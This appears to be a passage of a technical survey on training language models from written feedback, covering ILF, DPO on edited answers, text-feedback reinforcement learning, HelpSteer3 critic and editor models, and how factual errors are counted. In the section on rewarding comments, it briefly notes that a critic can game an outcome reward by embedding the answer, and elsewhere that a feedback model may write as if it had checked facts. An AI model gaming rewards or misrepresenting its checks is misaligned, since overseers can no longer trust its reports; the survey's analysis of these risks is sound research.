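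People can more easily check one issue in the passage it concerns. *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes such a check on 22 papers that language models had written and then revised after reviews. GPT-5 sorted the reviewers' complaints into 133 that came up again in reviews of the revised papers and 117 that did not. For each complaint, two of the researchers compared the matching paragraphs and counted an improvement only if both saw one.

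They agreed on 81 improvements in total, so at least 36 of the 117 complaints disappeared from the second reviews without an agreed improvement in the text. A selector that accepts a rewrite because a new reviewer doesn't repeat the complaint would have counted those complaints as fixed.

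## Training the model on the chosen rewrites

The last step of ILF is to fine-tune the model on the chosen rewrites. Each training example contains the original question and the chosen rewrite, but not the draft or the written feedback. The model therefore has to learn to write the better version on the first attempt.

### One round of ILF

1. The model writes a draft *y* for a question or document *x*.
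2. A person writes feedback *f* on the draft.
3. A rewriting model produces several rewrites from *x*, *y* and *f*.
4. A selector scores the rewrites, and the program keeps the best one, *y′*.
5. The developer collects many such pairs of *x* and *y′* and fine-tunes the model on them.

For each pair, the fine-tuning loss is

loss = −ln P(y′ | x)

which is the sum of −ln P for every token in the rewrite. Suppose the chosen iguana summary continues from "scene" to "was", and the model gives "was" a probability of 0.25. That token adds 1.39 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. The developer can then start another round with drafts from the improved model.

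### Deriving the objective

Scheurer and colleagues derive this loss from an ideal distribution of answers, in which better answers are more probable:

p*(y′ | x) ∝ e^(β × R(x, y′))

*R* is the quality of an answer, and β controls how strongly the distribution favours better answers, as *b* does in soft best-of-*n*. At β = 2, one extra point of quality makes an answer 7.4 times as likely.

Training should bring the model's distribution as close as possible to *p\**, as measured by the KL divergence from *p\** to the model. Only one part of that divergence depends on the model, so minimising it is the same as minimising

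loss(x) = −Σ p*(y′ | x) × ln P(y′ | x)

where the sum covers every possible answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning on samples from *p\**, and up to this point the derivation is exact. But nobody can draw samples from *p\**, because that would mean scoring every text the model could write.

Importance sampling gets round this by drawing answers from another distribution, *q*, and giving each one a weight of *p\**/*q*. If an answer should make up 10% of the training data but *q* produces it 40% of the time, its weight is 0.25. In ILF, *q* is the process of drafting, commenting and rewriting:

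q(y′ | x) = Σ P(y | x) × P(f | x, y) × P(y′ | x, y, f)

The sum covers every draft the model might write and every comment a person might make on it. Human feedback makes *q* useful because it moves the samples towards answers that are more likely under *p\**.

The weights still need a value for *q*, and calculating it would require the probability of every possible human comment. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that *q* is the same for all the sampled rewrites. It then cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1:

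weight of rewrite *i* = e^(β × Rᵢ) / Σ e^(β × Rⱼ)

If a model judge scores two rewrites 0.60 and 0.57, the higher-scoring one gets 51% of the weight at β = 1, 57% at β = 10 and 95% at β = 100. ILF takes β to infinity, so the top rewrite gets all the weight and the loss becomes −ln P(y′ | x) for that rewrite alone.

Scheurer and colleagues also derive ILF as a form of Bayesian inference. In this derivation, the algorithm alternates between using feedback to sample better answers and training the model on them, which explains why the full algorithm runs in rounds.

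### Where the approximations fail

The summary experiment approximates the sums over all possible drafts, comments and rewrites with one draft, one comment and five rewrites. Because the weights always add up to 1, the best rewrite counts in full even when all five are bad. For example, if all five rewrites of the iguana summary mention *Planet Earth II*, one of them still goes into the training data.

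The assumption that *q* is constant is harder to defend. Scheurer and colleagues argue that good human feedback makes the samples equally good, but equally good rewrites can have very different probabilities. The rewrites also differed in quality, since only about half addressed the main criticism. Suppose a rewriting model produces one of two equally good versions 90% of the time and the other 10%. Correct weights would give both versions the same influence, but ILF trains on the common one nine times as often. The trained model therefore picks up the rewriting model's tendencies. Some are useful, such as writing fluent English, which the judge's question about feedback doesn't test.

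ILF also uses the judge's score in place of an answer's quality, and that score doesn't reflect wrong feedback or new errors. Letting β go to infinity makes these mistakes do more harm, because a lead of 0.03 in the judge's score is then enough to exclude every other rewrite. This limit also weakens one claimed advantage of ILF over reinforcement learning, that it teaches a varied range of good answers instead of looking for the best, because the target distribution then contains only the best answers too.

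Chen and colleagues avoid some of these problems in their version for computer programs. They collect feedback only on drafts that fail their unit tests and train only on rewrites that pass. Quality is then either 0 or 1, so all passing rewrites tie, and the researchers pick one at random. They drop tasks with no passing rewrite. Training only on passing rewrites keeps out the faulty programs that the tests can detect, but the model gets no training on the tasks that were hardest to correct.

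### Results on Reddit summaries

OpenAI didn't let outside developers fine-tune the model that had written the drafts, so Scheurer and colleagues trained the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which hadn't been trained on human feedback. They used 5,000 examples for each method. Evaluators then ranked summaries of 698 other posts. The win rates below are against summaries written by the human annotators, and each has a standard error of a little under two percentage points.

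| Method | Main evaluation | Separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on unrevised drafts | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained with ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Model that wrote the drafts, best-of-64 | – | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 trained with ILF, best-of-64 | – | 50.8% |

The same ILF summaries won 31.3% of the time in one evaluation and 36.0% in the other, so comparisons are safe only within a column. The rise from 22.5% to 50.8% compares figures from different columns and probably overstates the improvement.

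More than half of the gain from 22.5% to 31.3% came from training GPT-3 on unrevised drafts, without any feedback. It is odd for a model trained to imitate another to outperform it, and the gap is only about two standard errors, so part of it may be luck. Feedback and rewriting added the remaining four points. ILF beat training on human summaries by 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, so the two methods were nearly tied.

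In the separate evaluation, choosing the best of 64 summaries added almost 15 points to ILF's win rate. The reward model that chose them had learned from people's comparisons, so most of the final result comes from comparisons, not written feedback. ILF still seemed to help, because the win rate was only 45.1% when the same reward model chose among summaries by the model that wrote the drafts. But some of that 5.7-point difference might also have appeared if GPT-3 had learned from unrevised drafts.

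With only 100 examples, ILF had a win rate of 19.6% against the new annotators' summaries. Training on unrevised drafts gave the same rate, and the model that wrote the drafts had a higher one. The 2022 study reported 51% with 100 pieces of feedback, but that was against summaries by Reddit users. Evaluators preferred the new annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' 72% of the time, so the later test was much harder. Neither study counted factual errors.

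### Why worse text can be better training data

The annotators' summaries were clearly better than the rewrites, but GPT-3 learned at least as much from the rewrites. Scheurer and colleagues think the rewrites were easier to imitate. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had an average loss per token of 1.19 on the drafts, 1.37 on the rewrites and 1.61 on the human summaries. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 30%, 25% and 20%.

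A human summary contains many choices that the model would not have made, and most of them are unrelated to quality. For example, one annotator may begin with the writer's age and another with the question the writer wants answered. The model has to learn all these choices from a few thousand examples, and training on them more than once led to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. A rewrite is mostly text that a similar model would have written anyway, so more of the training can go into the correction. The model trained on rewrites also predicted new rewrites better than the model trained on human summaries predicted new human summaries.

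The training text has to be better than what the model writes now but still similar to it. The drafts were the easiest of the three to imitate, but training on them gave the worst results.

Scheurer and colleagues found that training on rewrites changed GPT-3 more than training on human summaries did, with KL divergences from the original model of 1.10 and 0.55 nats, respectively. They had expected the opposite, and the result doesn't fit the explanation above well, because training on rewrites should change the model less if they are closer to its own writing. However, they measured the divergence on text that the models generated without a prompt, so it may reveal little about how the models' summaries changed.

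The researchers also trained GPT-3 to write feedback on a draft and then rewrite it. In the separate evaluation, this version won only 26.1% of the time. Learning to do both from 5,000 examples was probably too hard.

### Further rounds

In a small test, training in repeated rounds made no clear difference. Scheurer and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 100 rewrites, had it summarize 100 new posts, collected feedback on those summaries and trained it again, for up to three rounds. Its summaries beat those of a model trained in one go on the same number of first-round rewrites 49.4% of the time after two rounds and 50.9% after three.

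A fresh copy of GPT-3 trained on the pooled rewrites from all three rounds won 55.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that a model forgets what it learned earlier when it trains on one small batch after another. But a copy trained on the pooled rewrites from two rounds won only 48.9% of the time, so the evidence for repeating ILF is weak.

### Programs that pass their tests

Chen and colleagues had at least one passing rewrite for each of 78 tasks that CodeGen-Mono had failed. They fine-tuned the model on one passing rewrite per task, then had it write 30 programs for each of 100 new tasks.

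The one-attempt pass rate is the average share of programs that pass. The ten-attempt rate is the chance that at least one of ten programs passes. If *c* of the 30 programs for a task pass, that chance is

1 − C(30 − c, 10) / C(30, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With six passing programs, the one-attempt rate is 20% and the ten-attempt rate is 93%.

| Training data | One attempt | Ten attempts |
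|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference programs from the dataset | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Rewrites from human feedback (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| ILF with GPT-3.5 as the rewriting model | 34% | 68% |
| ILF with GPT-4 as the rewriting model | 32% | 65% |
| Feedback and rewrites from InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |

ILF scored 36%, ten points above the original model, which is a large gain from 78 examples. Chen and colleagues emphasise the rise from 22%, but that was the score of a model that training on reference programs had made worse. ILF's three-point lead over human repairs could be chance, since there were only 100 test tasks.

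The results follow the same pattern as those for the summaries. More of the reference programs than of the human repairs had a perplexity above 100, so the model gave their tokens a typical probability below 1%. People made their repairs with as few changes to the model's code as possible, and these repairs were much better training data. How closely the training programs resemble the model's own code may also explain why GPT-4, a far stronger programmer, was no better as the rewriting model than a fine-tuned copy of CodeGen-Mono.

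Feedback from InstructGPT gave no improvement over the original model. In a sample of 50 comments, InstructGPT found nothing to correct in a faulty program 14% of the time, and another 8% of the comments were irrelevant. For example, one program was supposed to count the letters whose position in a word matches their position in the alphabet, but it counted capital letters. InstructGPT's whole comment was "Great job!" Human comments were almost three times as long and covered 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's.

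InstructGPT's feedback on up to 200 tasks helped a little, but less than 122 pieces of human feedback did. The researchers expected this gap to narrow as models improved. Human feedback was expensive, though. Each program took an annotator 27 minutes on average and cost $23, including a repair that ILF doesn't strictly need.

### Keeping the draft as a bad example

ILF does not use the draft after choosing a rewrite, although the draft could show the model what to avoid. Developers can instead use both as a preference pair, with the corrected answer preferred and the original rejected. Each edit therefore also provides a comparison, as long as it improves the answer.

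Developers can train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO has the same goal as much reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward *r* without moving far from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. If λ sets the penalty for moving away, the best possible distribution is

P(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ)

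This resembles the ILF target but includes the reference model's own probabilities. ILF has a similar effect by accident because it ignores *q*, which leaves the rewriting model's probabilities in the training data.

Solving the formula for the reward gives λ × ln(P/P_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so DPO needs no separate reward model. For a corrected answer *y⁺* and its original *y⁻*, the loss is

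margin = λ × [ln(P(y⁺ | x) / P_ref(y⁺ | x)) − ln(P(y⁻ | x) / P_ref(y⁻ | x))]

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−margin))

When training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose λ is 0.1, and training raises the corrected answer's log-probability by 3 and lowers the original answer's by 7. The margin is then 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

DPO suits small edits because the opening shared by the draft and the edit cancels out. The two versions of the iguana summary are identical as far as "scene", so those tokens contribute equally to both halves of the margin. Training acts only on what follows, where one version names the series and the other doesn't. ILF, by contrast, trains on every token of the rewrite, including those that were already fine.

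However, the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the corrected answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the original's by 15, the margin is 1.4 and the loss is 0.22. This loss is lower than in the previous example, even though the model has become less likely to write the correction. The lost probability may go to answers that no annotator has seen. One remedy, which Meta used for Llama 3, is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer.

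*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes this training. Annotators compared two answers and could then improve the better one, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback to revise it. The edited answer ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one, giving three pairs instead of one. The edited and chosen answers may differ by a single correction, so that pair is more informative about what the annotator wanted than the two original answers, which may differ in many ways. RLHF-V makes similar pairs from people's corrections of image descriptions.

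If annotators mostly delete unsupported claims, the edited answers will usually be shorter than the originals, and a model trained on such pairs may learn to be brief rather than accurate.

### Letting the second attempt train the first

Newer methods collect feedback continually while the model trains. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that gets written feedback during training but has to answer without it afterwards. The feedback came from a model judge, Qwen3-235B, not people. The model being trained was the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences.

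For each question *x*, the learner writes several first attempts. The judge comments on each one, and the learner uses the comment to write a second attempt, *y′*. Training then changes the probability of *y′* as an answer to the question alone. The size and direction of the change depend on

R(x, y′) − b

where *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one on tasks with a definite answer, and *b* is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts were correct, so *b* is 0.25. A correct second attempt counts for 0.75 and becomes more probable, while a wrong one counts for −0.25 and becomes less probable. If all eight first attempts were correct, a correct second attempt changes nothing, because the model has no more to learn from it.

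The more usual method is to subtract the second attempts' average score from each one's score, but when feedback is good, the model then learns nothing from many questions. If second attempts are right 95% of the time, all eight will be right for 66% of questions. Each of those attempts would score exactly the average, so the model would learn nothing from them, even if most of its first attempts had failed.

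Training only on accepted rewrites, as Chen and colleagues did, is a special case in which *b* is always 0. Correct rewrites get full weight even when the model usually answers the question correctly on the first attempt, and wrong rewrites have no effect on training. Song and colleagues tested this version on logic puzzles and mathematics, and it did worse than subtracting either average.

Song and colleagues' experiments are also relevant to the weakest step in the ILF derivation. For their method, an exact calculation would multiply each update by the probability of the second attempt without the feedback, divided by its probability with the feedback. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so small differences build up. If each token's ratio is 0.95, the product over 200 tokens is about 0.00004, and if it is 1.05, the product is about 17,000. A few answers would then dominate the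 training. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and worked better when they left the ratio out, even compared with capping it. ILF needs different weights, but calculating them also involves dividing by the rewriting model's probabilities, so ignoring them may do less harm than the theory suggests.

A second method, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the judge's comment on each attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The results below are for first attempts, made without feedback. Reward-only training used no comments. Two-attempt training rewarded both attempts but did not use the second to train the first.

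| Test | Before training | Reward only | Two attempts | Second trains first | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench, score out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

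In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out who is lying, and in Shortest Path it has to find a route. MATH500 contains competition math problems, DAPO and DeepMath are sets of training problems, and LitBench tests story writing.

On both puzzles, letting the model try again after seeing feedback on its first attempt was no better than reward-only training, because the model learned to use feedback that it wouldn't have later. Using the second attempt to train the first more than doubled the score. The gains in mathematics were only two to eight points over reward-only training, probably because the test problems were less like the training problems.

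When Song and colleagues replaced each comment with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct, the model learned less from the second attempts, so the content of the comments mattered. But the judge was a far larger model, and its comments may have supplied knowledge that the model being trained lacked. Human feedback could do the same, though people can't comment on every attempt in a training run of this kind. None of these tests measured factual errors in ordinary prose.

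### Pooling several failures

Each second attempt described above responds to one failed answer. GOLF, the method in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, puts all the failed attempts at a question into one prompt, along with a model's criticism of each. The learner can then combine the good parts of different attempts in its rewrites.

GOLF also uses rewrites more sparingly to train first attempts. By default, it adds one only when every attempt at a question has failed. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model nothing to learn from. Replacing one failure with a successful rewrite raises the average to 0.125, so the rewrite counts for 0.875 and each remaining failure for −0.125. GOLF keeps the probability ratios that Song and colleagues dropped, but compresses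 them so none can exceed 1. It also trains the model to rewrite better, which should give it better examples later.

On five tests of conversation and writing, GOLF raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 24.3 to 50.2. A similar method that used criticism of single attempts reached 40.9. Almost half of that gap came from one of the six averaged measures, a win rate adjusted for length. With Qwen-3-8B as the learner, GOLF led by only 2.3 points, 69.3 to 67.0, so pooling failures may help less when the model is already good at the task. Models supplied both the criticism and the final scores, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed the improvement.

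## Models that learn to criticise and edit from human examples

Once people have commented on thousands of answers, a developer can train one model to write similar comments on new answers and another to make the changes. The user then gets a corrected answer without anyone having to read it first. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at NVIDIA. Models that write comments can also point out errors to human raters, but in this system the comments go straight to the editing model.

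### Comments from one group, edits from another

The requests came from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT. They cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Other models wrote two new answers to each request, and more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries commented on the answers. Annotators began each comment by rating the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, and explained why in 2 to 10 sentences. They could look up facts online but could not use language models.

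As with the HelpSteer2 comparisons, three to five people judged each answer, and the researchers kept only the three comments whose helpfulness judgements were closest to one another. They had read early samples and found that outliers were usually mistaken.

A separate group of annotators then edited the answers to follow the comments. They skipped answers that most people had called perfect, and those so bad that they needed to be rewritten from scratch. The whole process produced comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

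Many of the early edits ignored the comments and followed the editor's own opinion. When the researchers looked into these disagreements, they found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. The researchers suspect that editors had a reason to overlook serious faults, because fixing them took more work. These bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same answers lengthened them by 33.

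The researchers kept the bad edits as examples of what to avoid. In one case, a user had typed only "Tourism marriage", and the answer described destination weddings in eight numbered points. An annotator commented that "unique experiences" was too generic to be a separate point. The good edit deletes that point and changes nothing else of substance. The bad edit also drops the point about the local economy and adds that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad.

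That addition might help a couple planning a wedding, and the edit is bad only because no comment asked for the extra changes. Training on such pairs therefore teaches a model to follow comments closely, even when they are wrong.

### Training the feedback and edit models

Both models started as copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. The feedback model learned to write an annotator's comment *f* on an answer *y* to a request *x*. The edit model learned to write the human edit *y⁺* from the same answer and up to three comments. The researchers used the ordinary fine-tuning loss for both.

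The edit model should learn to act on every comment, so the researchers removed comments that the human editor had ignored. Nobody had recorded which comments were ignored, but each editor had written a short summary of the changes, and a language model checked whether that summary dealt with each comment. The order of the comments also shouldn't matter, so the researchers turned an edit with three comments into six training examples, one for each order.

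To correct a new draft, the feedback model writes ten comments. The program discards any that call the draft perfectly helpful and randomly selects up to three of the rest. The edit model then rewrites the draft once.

At first, the edit model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. Wang and colleagues think the training loss encouraged this. The loss is summed over tokens, and a human edit keeps most of the draft's tokens, so a model that copies the draft predicts nearly every token correctly.

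Always choosing the most likely token, as the researchers did here, could make the problem worse. Suppose a draft has ten places where an editor might change something, and editors change each one 30% of the time, independently. Editors would change at least one place in 97% of drafts. But leaving the text alone is the most likely choice at each place, so the model would change nothing.

Reinforcement learning stopped the edit model from copying drafts unchanged. The researchers first trained an edit reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 3,274 answers that had both a good and a bad edit. The good edit was paired with the bad one in half of the pairs and with an unchanged copy of the draft in the rest, so the reward model learned to give copies low scores.

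The edit model then wrote four rewrites of each draft, and training compared each one's score with the average of the other three. Suppose two of the rewrites are unchanged copies of the draft that score −1 each, and the other two score 1 and 2. Each copy scores 1.67 below the average of the others, so training makes it less likely, while the best rewrite scores 2.33 above and becomes more likely. After this training, the model no longer returned drafts unchanged.

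### What the Arena Hard scores can show

The main test was Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. More than half involve programming. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. The score is the percentage of wins, so it measures the judging model's preference, not factual accuracy.

The drafts below came from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, which NVIDIA had trained on human preferences. When there were several candidates, a reward model selected the final answer.

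| Method | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 85.0 | 83.5–86.5 |
| Edit model trained without comments | 84.5 | 83.1–85.9 |
| Draft model criticises and rewrites its own answer | 84.6 | 83.1–85.8 |
| Feedback and edit models, before reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 84.9–87.9 |
| Feedback and edit models | 87.0 | 85.5–88.7 |
| Best of 16 drafts, no editing | 88.5 | 87.3–90.0 |
| One draft, 16 useful comments | 89.0 | 87.5–90.3 |
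| One draft, best of 16 rewrites | 89.6 | 88.2–90.9 |
| 16 drafts, each rewritten, best one kept | 90.2 | 88.6–91.4 |
| 8 drafts, 16 useful comments on each | 91.0 | 90.0–92.2 |
| The same, with a different model choosing | 92.7 | 91.5–93.6 |

One round of comments and editing raised the score from 85.0 to 87.0. If the errors in the two scores are independent, that gap is about 1.8 standard errors, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Because all the methods answered the same 500 requests, a request-by-request comparison could show whether the improvement is real, but the researchers report only a separate interval for each method.

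The gain from the comments themselves is just as uncertain. The edit model trained without comments scored 84.5, which is best compared with the 86.4 that the model with comments scored before reinforcement learning. That extra training judged edits by whether they followed the comments, so it couldn't be used on a model without them. On AlpacaEval, a test with simpler requests, editing without comments did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4 with them and 57.6 for the drafts. Wang and colleagues conclude that comments help with hard requests and aren't needed for easy ones. This seems plausible, since a model can probably improve a simple answer without being told what is wrong with it.

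Reinforcement learning ended the copying but raised the score only from 86.4 to 87.0, a difference well within the intervals. Either many of the newly changed answers were no better than the drafts, or the test is too coarse to detect the improvement.

### Scaling drafts, comments and rewrites together

Many of the feedback model's comments described an answer without criticising it, so three comments usually contained only about two usable criticisms. To get more, the researchers generated up to 64 comments per answer and ranked them by how many of five words they contained: "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" and "but". This filter is crude, and the researchers acknowledge that it wastes computing power.

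With one draft, increasing the number of useful comments from about two to 16 raised the score from 87.0 to 89.0. Increasing the number of rewrites from two to 16 raised it from 88.4 to 89.6, and increasing the number of drafts from two to 16, each with its own rewrite, raised it from 89.0 to 90.2. The intervals overlap in all three comparisons.

Combining eight drafts with 16 useful comments on each scored 91.0. This is the best evidence that editing improves on selection alone, because best-of-16 reached only 88.5 and the two intervals barely touch. A different selection model then raised the score to 92.7, though the intervals for 91.0 and 92.7 overlap slightly. The researchers tried this model only after their first experiments had ended, on the same 500 requests, so 92.7 may be slightly too high.

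They say the combined method generates about 16 times as much text as a single answer, similar to best-of-16. That figure matches eight drafts and eight rewrites but seems to leave out the comments. Each draft needed its own set of 64 comments. If these were as long as the human ones, each set would fill about 28,000 characters, roughly as much as a dozen typical answers. Best-of-*n* with the same total amount of text might have closed some of the gap. The user waits only about twice as long as for one answer, because the system can write the drafts, comments and rewrites in parallel batches.

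### Weaker drafts and smaller critics

The models improved weaker drafts more. After one round of comments and editing, the score for answers by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct rose from 62.4 to 74.8, and the score for answers by Google's Gemma 2 27B rose from 47.5 to 76.2. These gains are far too large to be due to chance. But the editor has 70 billion parameters and Gemma has 27 billion, so much of Gemma's gain may come from the editor's own ability. The researchers didn't test an editor without comments on these drafts.

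Feedback and edit models with 8 billion parameters lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model's drafts from 18.3 to 15.8, while the larger pair raised it to 34.0. This test used versions of both pairs trained without reinforcement learning. In Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model could criticise a summary in detail, so part of the difficulty may be writing good criticism of open-ended answers.

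The system can also supply training data, much as in ILF. Wang and colleagues ran the combined method on about 22,000 requests and fine-tuned models on the final answers. The score of the model that had written the drafts rose from 85.0 to 88.4 (86.7–90.0) when it wrote a single answer with no comments or editing. This roughly matches best-of-16 with much less computation per answer.

### Forty-four answers judged by people

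The researchers also ran a small human evaluation. For each of 50 general requests, three of NVIDIA's own annotators compared a draft-only answer with one from the full system. The researchers excluded six requests because at least one annotator called both answers invalid. Of the other 44, the full system's answer was better in 16 cases, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. The annotators rated 13 of the 16 improvements only "slightly better".

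If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time, so the evaluation supports the Arena Hard results only weakly. It also covered none of the programming requests that make up most of Arena Hard.

The annotators often gave better factual accuracy, coherence and conciseness as reasons for their choices, but the researchers don't report how many factual errors either system made.

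The feedback model may not be good at finding false claims, because it can't look things up as the human annotators it imitates could. It may learn to write as if it had checked. In one example, it made three comments on a literature review about AI in patient care. One approved of the citation formatting and another complained that some references were off-topic, but none addressed whether the cited studies existed. When the researchers asked the untrained Nemotron model to criticise a review on the same subject, it called the citations fictional, but it had no way to check that either.

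### Rewarding comments that help

The feedback model gets a low loss for any comment that resembles an annotator's, whether or not the edit model can use it. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) instead reward a critic based on the attempt that follows its comment. A model called the actor attempts a problem, the critic comments, and the actor tries again. Both models get a reward of 1 if the second attempt is correct and 0 if it isn't. The method uses no human feedback, so it needs problems with answers that a program can check.

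The two models have to learn together, because the value of a comment depends on what the actor does with it. Singh and colleagues treat this as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. The critic looks for the best comments, given that the actor will adapt to them. If *J* is the probability that the second attempt is correct, training maximises

J(critic, actor) − λ × [J(critic, best actor) − J(critic, actor)]

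The "best actor" is the one that has fully adapted to this critic, and λ scales the penalty. The penalty is large when comments would help a better-adapted actor much more than the current one. If λ is 1, a critic whose comments lead to correct answers 40% of the time now and 50% after the actor adapts scores 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. A critic with 42% now and 70% after adaptation scores 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14. The penalty favours comments that the actor can already use.

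The results below are for the MATH-500 problems, with Llama models of about 1 billion parameters.

| Critic | Actor | Correct after second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 35.4% |
| Trained | Untrained | 38.0% |
| Fixed message | Trained | 39.6% |
| Trained | Trained, no penalty | 41.8% |
| Trained | Trained, with penalty | 46.6% |

The fixed message was a general instruction such as "Please think carefully and generate a correct output." Training both models helped more than training either one alone. It is less clear how much the penalty helped, because another table in the same study gives 44.6% for what appears to be the same pair of models. With 500 problems, each score also has a standard error of about two percentage points.

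Further comments soon stopped helping. With a different small model, one comment raised the score from 62.4% to 70.2% and a second raised it to 71.6%, but then it fell slightly. The plateau resembles the one in *Feedback Friction*, even though this critic was trained to be useful. An untrained version reached 65.6% on its second attempt, so part of the first gain probably came from trying again.

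A reward based on the outcome can also go to comments that didn't help. If the actor corrects 20% of its mistakes just by trying again, the comment "Try again" earns the reward 20% of the time. For this reason, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a comment for training only if the second attempt is correct and the comment itself passes a quality check.

The problem may be small in practice. *Critique-RL* (2025), which also trains critics with reinforcement learning, examined 600 comments that had led to a correct second attempt. Of these, 96.2% contained a correct judgement of the first attempt and 93.3% were of high quality. But a critic can also earn the reward by solving the task itself and putting the answer in its comment, and such a comment might well pass a quality check.

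### Using human comments to mark a critic's reasons

Two studies from 2026 judge what a critic writes against the human comments in HelpSteer3. Both train critics that compare two answers, explain their reasons and choose one. Such a critic can make the right choice for bad reasons, since a random guess is right half the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models acting as critics often choose the better answer for flawed reasons. The reasons were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In one example, a critic compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, called both factually correct, and chose the better one for its structure. The human annotator had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical inaccuracies, which an editor relying on the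 critic's comment would have left in.

One method rewards a critic for making the right choice and gives it a bonus when its main reasons match the human ones. A model judge decides how well they match. In a check of 49 examples, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critic's reasons were sound 42 times when it could compare them with the human comment, but only 24 times without it. This small test suggests that a person's written feedback gives a model judge information it can't easily supply itself.

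Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October, extend the idea to answers without human comments. They use 12,000 pairs of answers with human comments and 48,000 pairs that record only which answer was better. From the human comments, one model learns to list up to five points that a good comparison should mention. Another checks whether the critic got each point right, left it out or got it wrong. If *m* points are right, *u* are missing and *e* are wrong, the score is

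2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critic that gets two points right, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it left out the wrong point instead, it would score 4/6, or 0.67, so a wrong point lowers the score more than a missing one. The score counts only when the critic also chooses the right answer.

With a 12-billion-parameter critic, this reward cut the share of correct choices with unreliable reasons from 25.8% to 17.1%, as judged by GPT-5.5. In tests on mathematics, programming and a newer version of Arena Hard, two separate editing models also improved their answers more with comments from a smaller critic than with comments from critics trained in other ways.

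Li and colleagues also trained critics only to imitate the human comments, like the HelpSteer3 feedback model. Across seven tests of choosing the better answer, imitation lowered a 4-billion-parameter critic's average from 62.9% to 61.4%, while the full method raised it to 69.2%. The 12-billion-parameter critic gained two points from imitation and seven from the full method. These results and the failure of NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter models suggest that small critics improve more when their reasons are checked against human comments than when they copy the comments' wording.

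Li and colleagues' main results don't include a separate figure for factual errors. Among systems whose critic and editor both learned from human examples, Liu and colleagues' older work on news summaries provides more direct evidence on these errors.

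## How far factual errors fall against unassisted output

The same correction can look like a large or small fall in factual errors, depending on how researchers count them. Pegasus's summary of the iguana story makes roughly three claims: the BBC strongly refuted an accusation, the accusation concerned faking the iguana scene, and the scene belongs to *Planet Earth II*. Someone who labels whole summaries would record one faulty summary out of one, while someone who checks each claim would record one unsupported claim out of three. A program that checks the links between words might find nearly all of them supported.

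### Human labels and claim-by-claim checks

The simplest measure is a person's yes-or-no label for a whole answer. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting false answers, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that is false, invented, unsupported, misleading or inconsistent with its context. Agreement between annotators on this label was high (kappa of 0.92), probably because subject experts had already verified the questions and reference answers.

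Labeling a whole answer as hallucinated or not misses partial improvement. If a correction removes nine errors out of ten, the answer still counts as hallucinated. Long answers also do worse on this measure because they have more opportunities for error.

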